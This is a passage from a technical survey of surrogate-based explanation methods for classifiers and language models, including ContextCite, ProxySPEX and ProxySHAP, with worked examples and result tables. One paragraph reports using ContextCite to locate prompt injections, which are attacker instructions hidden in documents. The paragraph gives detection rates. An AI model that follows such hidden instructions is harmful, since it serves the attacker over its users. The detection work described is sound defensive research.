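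Sokol and colleagues also fitted a linear surrogate and a tree around the same point in a dataset of two interlocking crescents. The tree approximated the curved boundary with a few rectangular blocks, while the linear surrogate misclassified part of one crescent. They chose this point to make the difference visible, so the example shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) lets readers separate the effect of changing the sampling from the effect of changing the surrogate. It compares LIME with LEMON, which keeps a linear surrogate but samples inside a ball around the record, and with the paper's own method, HF-LIME, which samples the same way as LEMON but fits a surrogate made of connected straight pieces. Across five datasets, LEMON's typical error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's.

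The benefit of bent lines depends on the black box. In the narrowest neighborhoods of the wine data, LEMON and HF-LIME had almost equal errors for a neural network (0.007 and 0.008), because a smooth function is nearly straight at close range. For a random forest, whose output changes in steps, LEMON's error was 0.018 and HF-LIME's was 0.005.

The comparison with LIME is less reliable because the test points came from the same kind of ball that LEMON and HF-LIME used for fitting. Some of LIME's errors were above 0.8, while a constant prediction of 0.5 can't be wrong about a probability by more than 0.5. LIME's surrogate was therefore probably extrapolating far outside the region where it had been useful.

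### Fidelity, rule length and unstable trees

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tests NDT-LIME, which first fits an ordinary decision tree to LIME's weighted samples. The method then converts the tree into a small neural network, in which each yes-or-no split becomes a gradual transition, and adjusts all the splits together to match the black box. The study explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight datasets. It measured fidelity by R² and stability by how closely the feature scores from repeated runs agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement.

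| Dataset | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, ordinary tree | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.991 |
| Iris flowers | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.998 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.816 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.931 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
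| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.998 |
| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.990 |

The neural tree had higher fidelity than the ordinary tree on every dataset, and higher fidelity than the linear surrogate on all but one. But the ordinary tree did much worse than the linear surrogate on diabetes and Ames housing. GLIME, which keeps a linear surrogate and changes the sampling, had the highest fidelity on Ames housing (0.913) and breast cancer (0.825).

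Trees need long rules to match a black box that adds up many small contributions. Suppose the black box approves an application if at least five of ten criteria hold. A linear surrogate can express this with ten equal coefficients and a threshold. In an ordinary tree, every path to approval must check that five criteria hold, and every path to refusal must check that six fail, so no exact rule has fewer than five conditions. TREPAN can express the same decision with a single "m of n" split. Limiting a tree's depth keeps its rules short but reduces fidelity in such cases. An example in *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying surrogate trees, allows a depth of three, which would be too shallow here.

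Rules can be short when a few features decide the outcome. LORE's averaged about two conditions on the German credit data. The neural tree is harder to read than an ordinary decision tree because a soft split sends each record partly down both branches. With the study's settings, if a feature runs from 0 to 1, a value 0.1 above the threshold initially gives a signal of about 0.1, whereas a hard split would give 1. A rule traced along one path therefore simplifies the surrogate whose fidelity was measured. Ensembles of boosted trees are even harder to read, and tools that fit them use them only as an intermediate step.

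The neural tree is also less stable on digits, where it scored 0.816, while the linear and ordinary-tree surrogates scored at least 0.96 on every dataset. The study argues that some variation can help users discover a more faithful explanation, but this applies only to users who run the method several times and compare the results.

Feature importance scores may also hide changes in a tree's rules. If two features are almost equally good for the first split, a new sample can reverse their ranking and change every path below. Guidotti and colleagues measured such changes more directly by explaining each record ten times and comparing which features the rules used. For neural networks and support vector machines, the average overlap in features ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 with LORE and from 0.32 to 0.79 with Anchors. Two runs could therefore give an applicant different reasons for the same refusal,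 each stated as a definite rule.

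## ContextCite and LIME-LLM: surrogates for language models

When LIME explains a classifier, it fits its surrogate to a number the classifier outputs, such as the probability of "positive". A language model that writes text outputs a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so an explanation method needs a way to score the response. The inputs are also much longer. In TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the average article has 166 sentences and the longest has 872. The model has to process the article again for every perturbed copy, so LIME's default of 5,000 copies would take a great deal of computation.

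### How ContextCite works

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for finding which parts of a supplied text, called the context, led a language model to its response. The interpretable features are usually the context's sentences.

1. ContextCite splits the context into sentences.
2. It draws random masks that keep each sentence with a probability of one half, and deletes the other sentences.
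3. For each shortened context, it records the probability that the model would give the original response, word for word.
4. It converts each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. It fits a linear surrogate to the log-odds with the Lasso, counting all masks equally.
6. It returns the surrogate's weights as attributions.

In step 3, ContextCite gives the model the shortened context, the question and the original response, and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the response's tokens. The model doesn't write anything new. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. To explain a single statement in a longer response, ContextCite multiplies only the probabilities of that statement's tokens, given the text before it.

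Log-odds suit a linear surrogate because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas a surrogate fitted to probabilities can return values above 1 or below 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the method as roughly LIME without a kernel. Without a kernel, there is no kernel width to choose, and the attributions reflect how the model behaves when about half the sentences in the context are missing.

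### A three-sentence example

Suppose a user asks in which country a museum's architect was born, and the model answers "Chile". The context has three sentences:

1. "Ana Ruiz designed the museum."
2. "Ruiz was born in Chile."
3. "The museum closes on Mondays."

The third sentence has no effect on the answer, so four rows cover all eight masks:

| Sentences kept, apart from the third | Probability of "Chile" | Log-odds |
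|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.012 | −4.4 |
| 1 only | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 2 only | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | +2.2 |

Sentence 1 adds 2.2 to the log-odds whether or not sentence 2 is present, and sentence 2 always adds 4.4. The weights are therefore 2.2, 4.4 and 0, apart from slight shrinkage by the Lasso penalty. Sentence 1 multiplies the odds of "Chile" by about 9, and sentence 2 multiplies them by about 81.

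On the probability scale, the same two sentences interact. Sentence 1 adds 0.09 when sentence 2 is missing and 0.4 when sentence 2 is present. So the choice of score determines whether a linear surrogate can fit.

The fit is worse when the context repeats information. Suppose the third sentence is instead "Ruiz's birthplace was Chile", so that either statement of the birthplace is enough. Sentences 2 and 3 now each add 4.4 if the other is missing and nothing if it is present, so each gets a weight of 2.2. All three sentences have the same attribution, although deleting sentence 1 lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5 and deleting only one of the others changes nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say repeated information is a likely cause of failure. They suggest setting aside a few masks to check whether the surrogate predicts their outcomes.

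### Why few queries can be enough

In one example, ContextCite explained a response about the weather in Antarctica with 32 masks, although the context had 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 observations, but the Lasso can if nearly all the weights are zero.

If only one sentence matters, each query shows whether that sentence was kept, which rules out about half of the remaining candidates. After ten queries, there is about a 9% chance that any of the 97 irrelevant sentences still fits the results. Removing one sentence at a time would take up to 98 queries.

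More generally, if k of the d sentences matter, the number of masks needed grows in proportion to k · log d. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take this from a theorem about the Lasso, which applies because ContextCite keeps or drops each sentence independently. Doubling the number of relevant sentences doubles the number of masks needed, as does increasing the total from 100 sentences to 10,000.

To check that few sentences matter in practice, the researchers removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The number was usually small, both for news summaries and for questions about Wikipedia articles, but this count can miss sentences whose information is repeated elsewhere. Single words are harder to handle because a statement may depend on many of them and they depend on each other. When the researchers used words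 as features, the surrogate predicted the effects of deletions less well.

### Tests of ContextCite

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One test deleted the one, three or five sentences with the highest attributions and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. The other measured how well the attributions predicted the ranking of new random masks by their effect.

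With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and one-at-a-time removal. Using up to 256 masks improved it further. Attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few masks.

The researchers also used ContextCite to look for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. ContextCite ranked the injected sentence first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama. On Phi, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimized ones. The paper's summary figure of more than 95% holds only if we pool the three sets. Every context in these tests contained an attack, and some sentence always ranks first, so a high rank alone can't show that an attack is present.

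In one failure, Phi refused to summarize an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire rather than to the injected text. But Phi also refused to discuss that sentence without the injection, so the attribution may have been correct.

Attributions can also improve answers. Llama answered questions more accurately when given only the sentences with the highest attributions for its original answer. This removes distractions that made the model misread the relevant sentence, but it can't correct an answer that came from the wrong sentence.

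The researchers estimate that an explanation with 32 masks takes 32 times as much compute as generating the response. The queries can run in parallel, and the same queries can be used to explain every statement in the response.

### AttriBoT: cheaper removal of one sentence at a time

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, went back to removing one sentence at a time and made it cheaper. A sentence's attribution is how far the log-probability of the response falls without it. AttriBoT fits no surrogate to these differences. It combines several shortcuts:

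- It stores the model's intermediate results for the text before the deleted sentence and reuses them. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times faster.
- It removes whole paragraphs first and examines single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter most. The effect of removing a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate effects.
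- It calculates the probabilities with a smaller model from the same family. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, attributions from the 8-billion version had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own, and those from the 1-billion version 0.88.

Together, the shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so explaining a response can take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. But if AttriBoT uses only the smaller model, the attributions describe how that model depends on the context, and the large model may depend on it differently for a particular response.

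Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy at a cost lower by orders of magnitude. They defined accuracy as agreement with exact one-at-a-time removal by the large model, which ContextCite doesn't try to estimate. The two targets differ most when information is repeated. In the museum example with two statements of the birthplace, exact removal gives both of them zero, and a perfect approximation would do the same. AttriBoT is a good choice for long contexts with little repetition, and ContextCite is safer when several retrieved documents may state the same fact. (Later tools fit boosted trees to capture such interactions between passages.)

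### Scoring a response when probabilities are hidden

Many commercial language models return only text, so an explanation tool has to have the model write a new response to each perturbed prompt and measure how much of the original response remains.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) adapts LIME by deleting prompt sentences, collecting up to 1,000 new responses, and comparing each with the sentence being explained. It scores the comparisons with BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by the similarity of their embeddings. Unlike the probability of the original wording, BERTScore stays high if the model expresses the same idea in other words. But it may also stay high when the new response changes only a date, which could be the fact the user cares about.

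*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) measures the change in the response by Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. It then fits a weighted linear surrogate that relates this distance to the words of the prompt. The attributions show which words change the output, but not which ones favor a particular statement in it.

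Rezaee and colleagues' main method, ESCI, replaces probability with a learned score called energy. They train a network on 20,000 prompts with the black box's responses. It learns to give low energy to real pairs and high energy to false ones, such as a prompt with a human's answer or part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences by minimizing

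energy(selected sentences, target) − energy(remaining sentences, target) + a penalty for selecting many.

The target is the response sentence being explained. ESCI needs no queries after training, so if LIME uses 1,000 queries per prompt, it matches ESCI's 20,000 training queries after 20 prompts. But energy measures which prompt sentences usually go with such a response, and ESCI doesn't test whether this response depends on part of the user's own prompt by deleting that part.

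To test the methods, the researchers had two language models write short biographies from lists of facts. They gave each model only the selected facts, or only the remaining ones, and had another model judge whether the new biography implied the original sentence. The table shows the difference between the two scores; higher is better.

| How the facts were selected | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
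| LIME with BERTScore | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| Matching words and names | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| Asking the model itself | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

LIME did slightly better than ESCI on both models, and much better when the researchers measured similarity of meaning instead of implication. A version of LIME that used Llama's probabilities scored 0.149, so hiding the probabilities made little difference in this test. ESCI's advantage is its efficiency for explaining many similar prompts. Asking the model itself gave the best result for Gemma but a poor one for Llama, so this method is hard to rely on without a check.

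### Broken text and fluent replacements

Deleting whole sentences usually leaves readable text, but it can change what the remaining sentences mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

Deleting words does more damage. For example, "The movie was bad" can become "movie bad", and the classifier's output may then reflect the broken grammar as much as the missing words.

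A language model can fill the gaps with realistic replacements, but predictable words may then get almost no attribution, however much the classifier depends on them. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that replaces one word at a time with suggestions from BERT, an early language model, and averages the classifier's outputs, weighting each by the probability of the suggestion. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98, so the average consists almost entirely of the classifier's output for the original text. Even if every other suggestion changed the output from 1 to 0, the average would be only 0.02 below the original output.

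Pham and colleagues found no evidence that this method was better than deleting the word. Deleting one word hardly affected the classifiers' accuracy, so there was little damage to repair. BERT's replacements did help LIME, which removes about half the words on average. When the researchers removed the words LIME ranked highest and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell further if LIME had used BERT. But the rankings didn't match the words people had highlighted any better.

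### LLiMe and LIME-LLM

More recent methods use large language models to write the perturbed texts. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) generates variants that, unlike those made by deletion, can contain words missing from the original. It makes sure that the variants cover all of the classifier's labels, and it also returns the edits that would change the prediction most.

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that a free paraphrase changes grammar, tone and vocabulary together, so the surrogate can't tell which change mattered. Their method controls the rewriting more tightly:

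1. It draws a mask, and a language model writes exactly one variant for it.
2. The language model must copy the kept words exactly and fill only the gaps.
3. For half of the variants, the new words should preserve the predicted label. For the other half, they should push the prediction toward a different label, and the masks favor words that already seem important.
4. The classifier scores the variants, usually 20 in total.
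5. LIME-LLM weights each variant by its similarity to the original in both words and meaning, and fits a linear surrogate.

Mihaila and colleagues explained BERT classifiers rather than models that write text. They used 50 texts from each of three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the variants of each text. The score is the probability that an explanation ranks a word people highlighted above one they didn't, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

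| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scored highest on all three datasets. With 50 texts, its 0.016 lead over integrated gradients on film reviews could easily be chance. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful posts, probably because of safety filters, so its score there means little.

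The reported gains over LIME, from 34% to 135%, are even less reliable. LIME's score of 0.255 on ungrammatical sentences is far below chance, so it usually ranked the highlighted words below the others. Reversing its rankings would give 0.745 on ungrammatical sentences and 0.664 on hateful posts, both better than LIME-LLM. One possible cause is that LIME's package explains label 1 unless the user asks for another. In CoLA, label 1 means "acceptable", but the test used only unacceptable sentences. Always explaining label 1 would also pull the score toward 0.5 on film reviews, where half the texts were negative, and LIME scored 0.510 there. The comparison therefore doesn't show that fluent variants are better than deletion.

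Agreement with people is also an indirect measure of whether an explanation is correct. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which nobody would highlight as evidence of atheism, so a correct explanation of the classifier would have scored badly.

### What a rewrite adds

LIME-LLM's rules leave the kept words unchanged, but the replacements still affect the result. Suppose a classifier gives "a dull film" a 0.9 probability of being negative.

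| Change to "dull" | Probability of "negative" | Apparent effect of "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Replaced with "slow" | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Replaced with "brilliant" | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The mask is the same in all three rows. The surrogate's input records only that "dull" is missing, so the coefficient for "dull" depends on which replacements the language model tends to generate. If the mask also removes "film" and the new text is "a brilliant book", the surrogate attributes part of the change in the prediction to "film". With 20 variants of a review that may have 20 words, there is little data to separate the effects of the two words.

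The rewriting model can also affect which words appear important. If it changes the sentiment by editing the words that a person would choose, the attributions may agree with human judgments partly for that reason. Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's final layer and checked whether the attributions changed, a test that could help detect this effect. With the BERT replacements, the attributions of predictable words such as "stepping" stayed near zero even after the layer was randomized.

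Mihaila and colleagues reply that their method doesn't depend on one particular language model, because it still beat LIME on film reviews when GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3 Flash wrote the variants. But the choice of rewriting model does influence the explanation. With the same classifier and texts, the score on film reviews was 0.578 with GPT-4.1, 0.681 with Claude and 0.682 with Gemini. On hateful posts, it ranged from 0.550 to 0.659. Users can check for this influence by repeating an explanation with a second rewriting model.

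### Dependence, support and internal computation

An attribution from ContextCite shows that the response depended on a sentence, whether or not the sentence supports the response. In one of Rezaee and colleagues' examples, a sentence in the prompt gave a baseball player's birth date as March 28, 1969, but Llama gave the year as 1968. That sentence probably led Llama to include a birth date, so it should get a high attribution even though it contradicts the response.

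Conversely, a sentence in the context can support a response but get a low attribution. This happens if the model had already learned the fact in training, or if the statement follows from something earlier in the response. When a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age depends on the sentence before it. ContextCite holds that sentence fixed, so the attribution for the age may miss the context passage that gave the birth year.

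Attributions also don't reveal the computation inside the model. In the museum example, "Ruiz was born in Chile" alone gave "Chile" a probability of 0.5. The model may have inferred that Ruiz was the architect, or it may have repeated the only country in the text. Both processes could produce the same eight probabilities, and therefore the same attributions. Adding the sentence "The museum's director was born in Peru" and querying the model again would help tell them apart.

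## ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP: fitting boosted trees first, then reading the explanation from them

LIME, Kernel SHAP and ContextCite normally fit a linear surrogate and report its coefficients, so the surrogate must be simple enough for a person to read. Several methods published since 2025 remove this restriction. They first fit hundreds or thousands of decision trees to the black box's outputs, then compute a short explanation from the structure of the trees. The trees are too complex for a person to read, but they can match the outputs more closely than a linear surrogate.

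A linear surrogate can't represent the last term in the exact formula for the "not good" review, 0.5 − 0.1 · not + 0.4 · good − 0.6 · (not and good). Adding a term for every possible interaction soon becomes impractical. Trees don't need a list of candidate interactions, because a path that splits on "not" and then on "good" represents the interaction between them, and the fitting procedure adds only splits that improve the match.

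The interaction may also be what the user most needs to know. In the museum example from the previous section, two sentences both gave the architect's birthplace, and a linear surrogate gave each of the context's three sentences an attribution of 2.2. With an interaction term, the two birthplace sentences get 4.4 each and the pair gets −4.4. These values show that either sentence is enough and that adding the other makes no difference.

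### Fourier coefficients on masks

Many of these methods describe the black box by its Fourier coefficients. There is one coefficient for every set T of features:

F(T) = average over all masks of (sign × output).

The sign is plus if the mask keeps an even number of the features in T, and minus if it keeps an odd number. For the two-word review, the signs and coefficients are:

| Set T | Neither kept (0.5) | "not" kept (0.4) | "good" kept (0.9) | Both kept (0.2) | F(T) |
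|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | + | + | + | + | 0.50 |
| "not" | + | − | + | − | 0.20 |
| "good" | + | + | − | − | −0.05 |
| "not" and "good" | + | − | − | + | −0.15 |

The coefficient for the empty set is the average output. The coefficient for "not" is half the difference between the average output without the word (0.7) and with it (0.3). Multiplying the coefficients by the same signs and adding them recovers every output. For the full review, this gives 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.2.

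Familiar attributions follow from the coefficients by simple formulas. The equal-weight linear fit gives each feature −2 · F(feature), which is −0.4 for "not" and +0.1 for "good". The interaction of −0.6 is four times the coefficient for the pair. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = −2 · Σ F(T) / |T|,

where the sum runs over the sets that contain i and have an odd number of features, and |T| is that number. With only two words, the single words are the only odd-sized sets, so the Shapley values equal the equal-weight coefficients. In the "not very good" example, where the black box returns 1 only if all three words are present, each single word and the triple have a coefficient of −1/8. Each Shapley value is therefore 2 · (1/8 + 1/24) = 1/3. Without the triple, it would be 1/4.

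### SPEX: finding the large coefficients with coded masks

An input with n features has 2ⁿ coefficients, but most are usually close to zero. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the large ones with a technique from error-correcting codes. In its example sentence, "Her acting never fails to impress," linear methods give both "never" and "fails" a positive attribution, although masking "never" turns the prediction from positive to negative. SPEX reports the two words as a pair.

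SPEX chooses its masks so that each large coefficient mostly shows up separately from the others. It then queries the same masks again with certain words flipped from kept to missing or from missing to kept. Flipping "never" reverses the sign of the coefficient for the pair "never" and "fails", while flipping "impress" leaves it unchanged. The pattern of sign changes over many flips identifies the words in each coefficient's set, and the code tolerates some noise in the black box's outputs.

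Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to inputs with up to about 1,000 features and predicted the outputs for new masks up to 20% better than linear methods. But with 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 queries to learn interactions of up to five features, which is too many for a large language model.

### ProxySPEX step by step

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, replaced the coded masks with random ones and the decoding with trees.

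1. ProxySPEX draws random masks, replaces the removed features with a placeholder, and queries the model. For a classifier, it records the score of one class. For a model that writes text, it records how likely the model finds its original response.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. Boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. The prediction is the sum of all the trees.
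3. It converts the trees into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the fidelity of the full set in tests on film reviews and captioned images.
4. It can refit the remaining coefficients to the recorded outputs by regression, and does so if this improves the fit on held-out masks.

The conversion in step 3 is exact and works upward from the leaves. Suppose a tree splits the two-word review first on "not" and then on "good". In the branch without "not", the output is 0.5 without "good" and 0.9 with it. The average is 0.7, and half the difference, subtracting the output with "good" from the output without it, is −0.2. In the branch with "not", the outputs are 0.4 and 0.2, which give 0.3 and +0.1. Averaging the results from the two branches gives the coefficients of the sets that lack "not", which are 0.5 for the empty set and −0.05 for "good". Taking half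 their difference in the same way gives the coefficients of the sets that contain "not", which are 0.2 for "not" alone and −0.15 for the pair. For an ensemble, ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients of its trees.

Trees are a good choice if the sets of features with large interactions contain smaller sets that also have large effects. Butler and colleagues call such interactions hierarchical. To check for them, they used SPEX on 20 inputs from tasks on film reviews and captioned images. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature from its set and checked whether the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients. It did more than 80% of the time.

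This evidence about language models in general is weaker than it looks, because the models tested were DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and CLIP, which compares images with captions. The Fourier representation also creates some of the hierarchy. For example, the words in "not very good" have an effect only when all three are present, yet all eight Fourier coefficients have the same size.

Trees can fail when there is no hierarchy. Suppose a black box returns 1 if exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature has any effect on average, so when a tree is built one split at a time, splitting on either feature first doesn't improve the fit. Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees performed poorly on artificial functions made of ten random interactions of five features each.

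### What ProxySPEX gains over Lasso and SPEX

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images, with 60 to 512 features per input. They measured fidelity by R² on 1,000 new random masks. On average, ProxySPEX's fidelity was about 15% to 25% higher than that of the Lasso, the linear method ContextCite uses. As the number of queries grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the Lasso had stopped. Removing the features ProxySPEX ranked most influential also changed the output over 20% more than removing the Lasso's choices.

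ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for the same fidelity on the film reviews and the captioned images. It was only about three times as fast for DistilBERT and five times as fast for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time.

The comparison with the Lasso doesn't cover the small numbers of queries ContextCite was designed for. The tests used at least 2n · log₂ n queries, which is about 1,300 for a context of 100 sentences, while ContextCite gave useful attributions with 32. A list of 200 coefficients is also too long to take in at a glance, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to understand than single attributions.

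The features can also be parts of the model itself, though this requires access to its internals. In another experiment, Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of 96 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and recorded its accuracy on 120 history questions. They used ProxySPEX and the Lasso separately to choose which heads to keep. On 111 other questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with the Lasso, which suggests that the interactions ProxySPEX found were useful beyond the data used to find them.

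### Why more queries may not remove the error

An explanation computed exactly from a surrogate is exact only for the surrogate. For "not very good", the equal-weight linear fit gives each word 1/4 instead of 1/3 even when fitted to all eight masks, so more queries can't correct this error.

Boosted trees have the same problem in a milder form. An ensemble of depth-three trees can't represent an interaction of four features, however many trees it contains. Keeping only 200 coefficients adds another source of error. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that such errors can remain even with unlimited queries.

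Some methods leave this error uncorrected. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each contributor of training images adds to the quality of an image generator. Training a new generator for every subset of contributors would take far too much computation, so the method gives the existing generator only the prompts associated with each subset. It then fits boosted trees to the resulting quality scores and computes Shapley values from the trees. These values are exact for the trees, but they can inherit errors from the fit and from using the existing generator instead of retraining.

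### Regression MSR: correcting the surrogate with its own errors

Regression MSR, which Witter and colleagues introduced in 2025, corrects the error. Write v for the black box, f for the surrogate, and v − f for the residual, the difference between their outputs on each mask. Because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values,

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(v − f).

The first term on the right can be computed exactly from the trees. Regression MSR estimates the second by random sampling, as the average over the sampled masks of

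(v(S) − f(S)) × cᵢ(S) / D(S).

D(S) is the probability of drawing mask S, and cᵢ(S) is the fraction that multiplies the mask's output in the Shapley formula, positive if the mask keeps feature i and negative if it doesn't.

For "not very good" and the equal-weight linear surrogate, the residuals are:

| Words kept | Black box | Surrogate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
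| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 |

The residual rises by 0.25 from the empty input to the full one. The three words play identical roles, so each has a residual Shapley value of 1/12. Adding this to the surrogate's 1/4 gives the correct value of 1/3.

The same sampling formula works without a surrogate, with f set to zero, but its random error is then proportional to the size of the outputs rather than the residuals. If the residuals are typically a tenth as large as the outputs, the surrogate reduces the random error to about a tenth. Getting the same reduction without a surrogate would take a hundred times as many queries.

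The correction is less reliable if it is calculated on the same masks used to train the trees, since a flexible model's errors are smaller on its training data than on other data. Witter and colleagues therefore split the masks into ten parts. They train the trees on nine parts, calculate the correction on the tenth, repeat this for each part, and average the results. The estimates are then correct on average over repeated runs, even if the trees fit badly. Using all the masks for both steps was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but the error was typically 1.8 times larger.

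Across eight datasets, with 40 queries per feature, Regression MSR with trees had an average squared error 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP, the improved version of Kernel SHAP. Its error was lower on every dataset except a real estate one, where both errors were tiny.

### ProxySHAP: exact interactions from every leaf

Regression MSR estimates one number per feature. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to interactions with a method called ProxySHAP.

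It needed a faster way to read interactions from trees, because a tree of depth d can have up to about 4ᵈ Fourier coefficients, or a million at a depth of ten. ProxySHAP instead goes through the leaves. An input reaches a leaf only if certain features are present and certain others are absent. In the two-word tree, the leaf for "good" without "not" has a value of 0.9 and contributes

0.9 · (1 − not) · good = 0.9 · good − 0.9 · (not and good).

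The other three leaves contribute

0.5 · (1 − not) · (1 − good), 0.4 · not · (1 − good) and 0.2 · (not and good).

Multiplying out all four and adding them gives 0.5 − 0.1 · not + 0.4 · good − 0.6 · (not and good), the exact formula for the review. Thies and colleagues derived a general formula for what each leaf adds to an interaction, so ProxySHAP needs only one pass over the trees for each interaction. This was orders of magnitude faster than computing interactions via Fourier coefficients. Features that never occur on the same path have no interaction in the surrogate, so the method can skip most combinations.

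ProxySHAP can also apply the residual correction, but the correction helps less with interactions than with single features. Thies and colleagues proved that for Shapley interactions of k ≥ 2 features, the variance of the sampling estimate can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of queries, where n is the number of features. With 100 features, this ratio is a hundred times larger for triples than for pairs. They recommend using the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when there are far more than nᵏ⁻¹ queries.

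An experiment with CLIP suggests that the second condition isn't always enough. It estimated interactions between pairs of features on inputs with 60 to 72 features, so even 1,000 queries were well above nᵏ⁻¹. The correction still made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanations. The experiment used Banzhaf interactions, for which the correction was generally less helpful than for Shapley interactions. Without the correction, ProxySHAP gave better explanations than ProxySPEX and the linear regression used in earlier work on this task.

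Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both small and large numbers of queries, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the black-box models for tabular data were themselves boosted trees, which may favor a surrogate of the same kind, but the advantage persisted for neural networks and artificial functions. A linear surrogate with added interaction terms sometimes beat the trees when there were few enough terms to fit. Tuning the trees' settings reduced the error considerably, so results with default settings may understate how accurate the approach can be.

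### OddSHAP: using trees only to choose the terms

OddSHAP (Fumagalli et al., 2026) uses boosted trees only to choose which interactions to include in a regression. Shapley values depend only on the odd part of the black box, as we saw with paired sampling. In Fourier terms, this part consists of the coefficients for odd-sized sets of features, so a regression for Shapley values can ignore even-sized sets, such as pairs.

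OddSHAP queries each mask together with its opposite and fits boosted trees to the outputs. From the trees, it picks the odd-sized sets of three or more features with the largest coefficients, then fits a regression with these sets and all the single features, using the Shapley weights. The final values come from this regression, so a bad choice of sets makes the estimate less precise, but it still reaches the correct values once the regression includes every mask. By default, OddSHAP allows one term for every ten queries. If there are fewer than ten queries per feature, it skips the regression and returns the trees' own Shapley values.

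Fumagalli and colleagues compared the methods using about 100 queries per feature. The table shows each method's squared error divided by that of Leverage SHAP, which uses linear regression. A value below 1 means the method had a lower error than Leverage SHAP.

| Data | Features | Trees alone | Trees with correction (Regression MSR) | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14 | 4.7 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
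| Real estate | 15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
| Images | 16 | 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 13 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Artificial data 1 | 60 | 1.9 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
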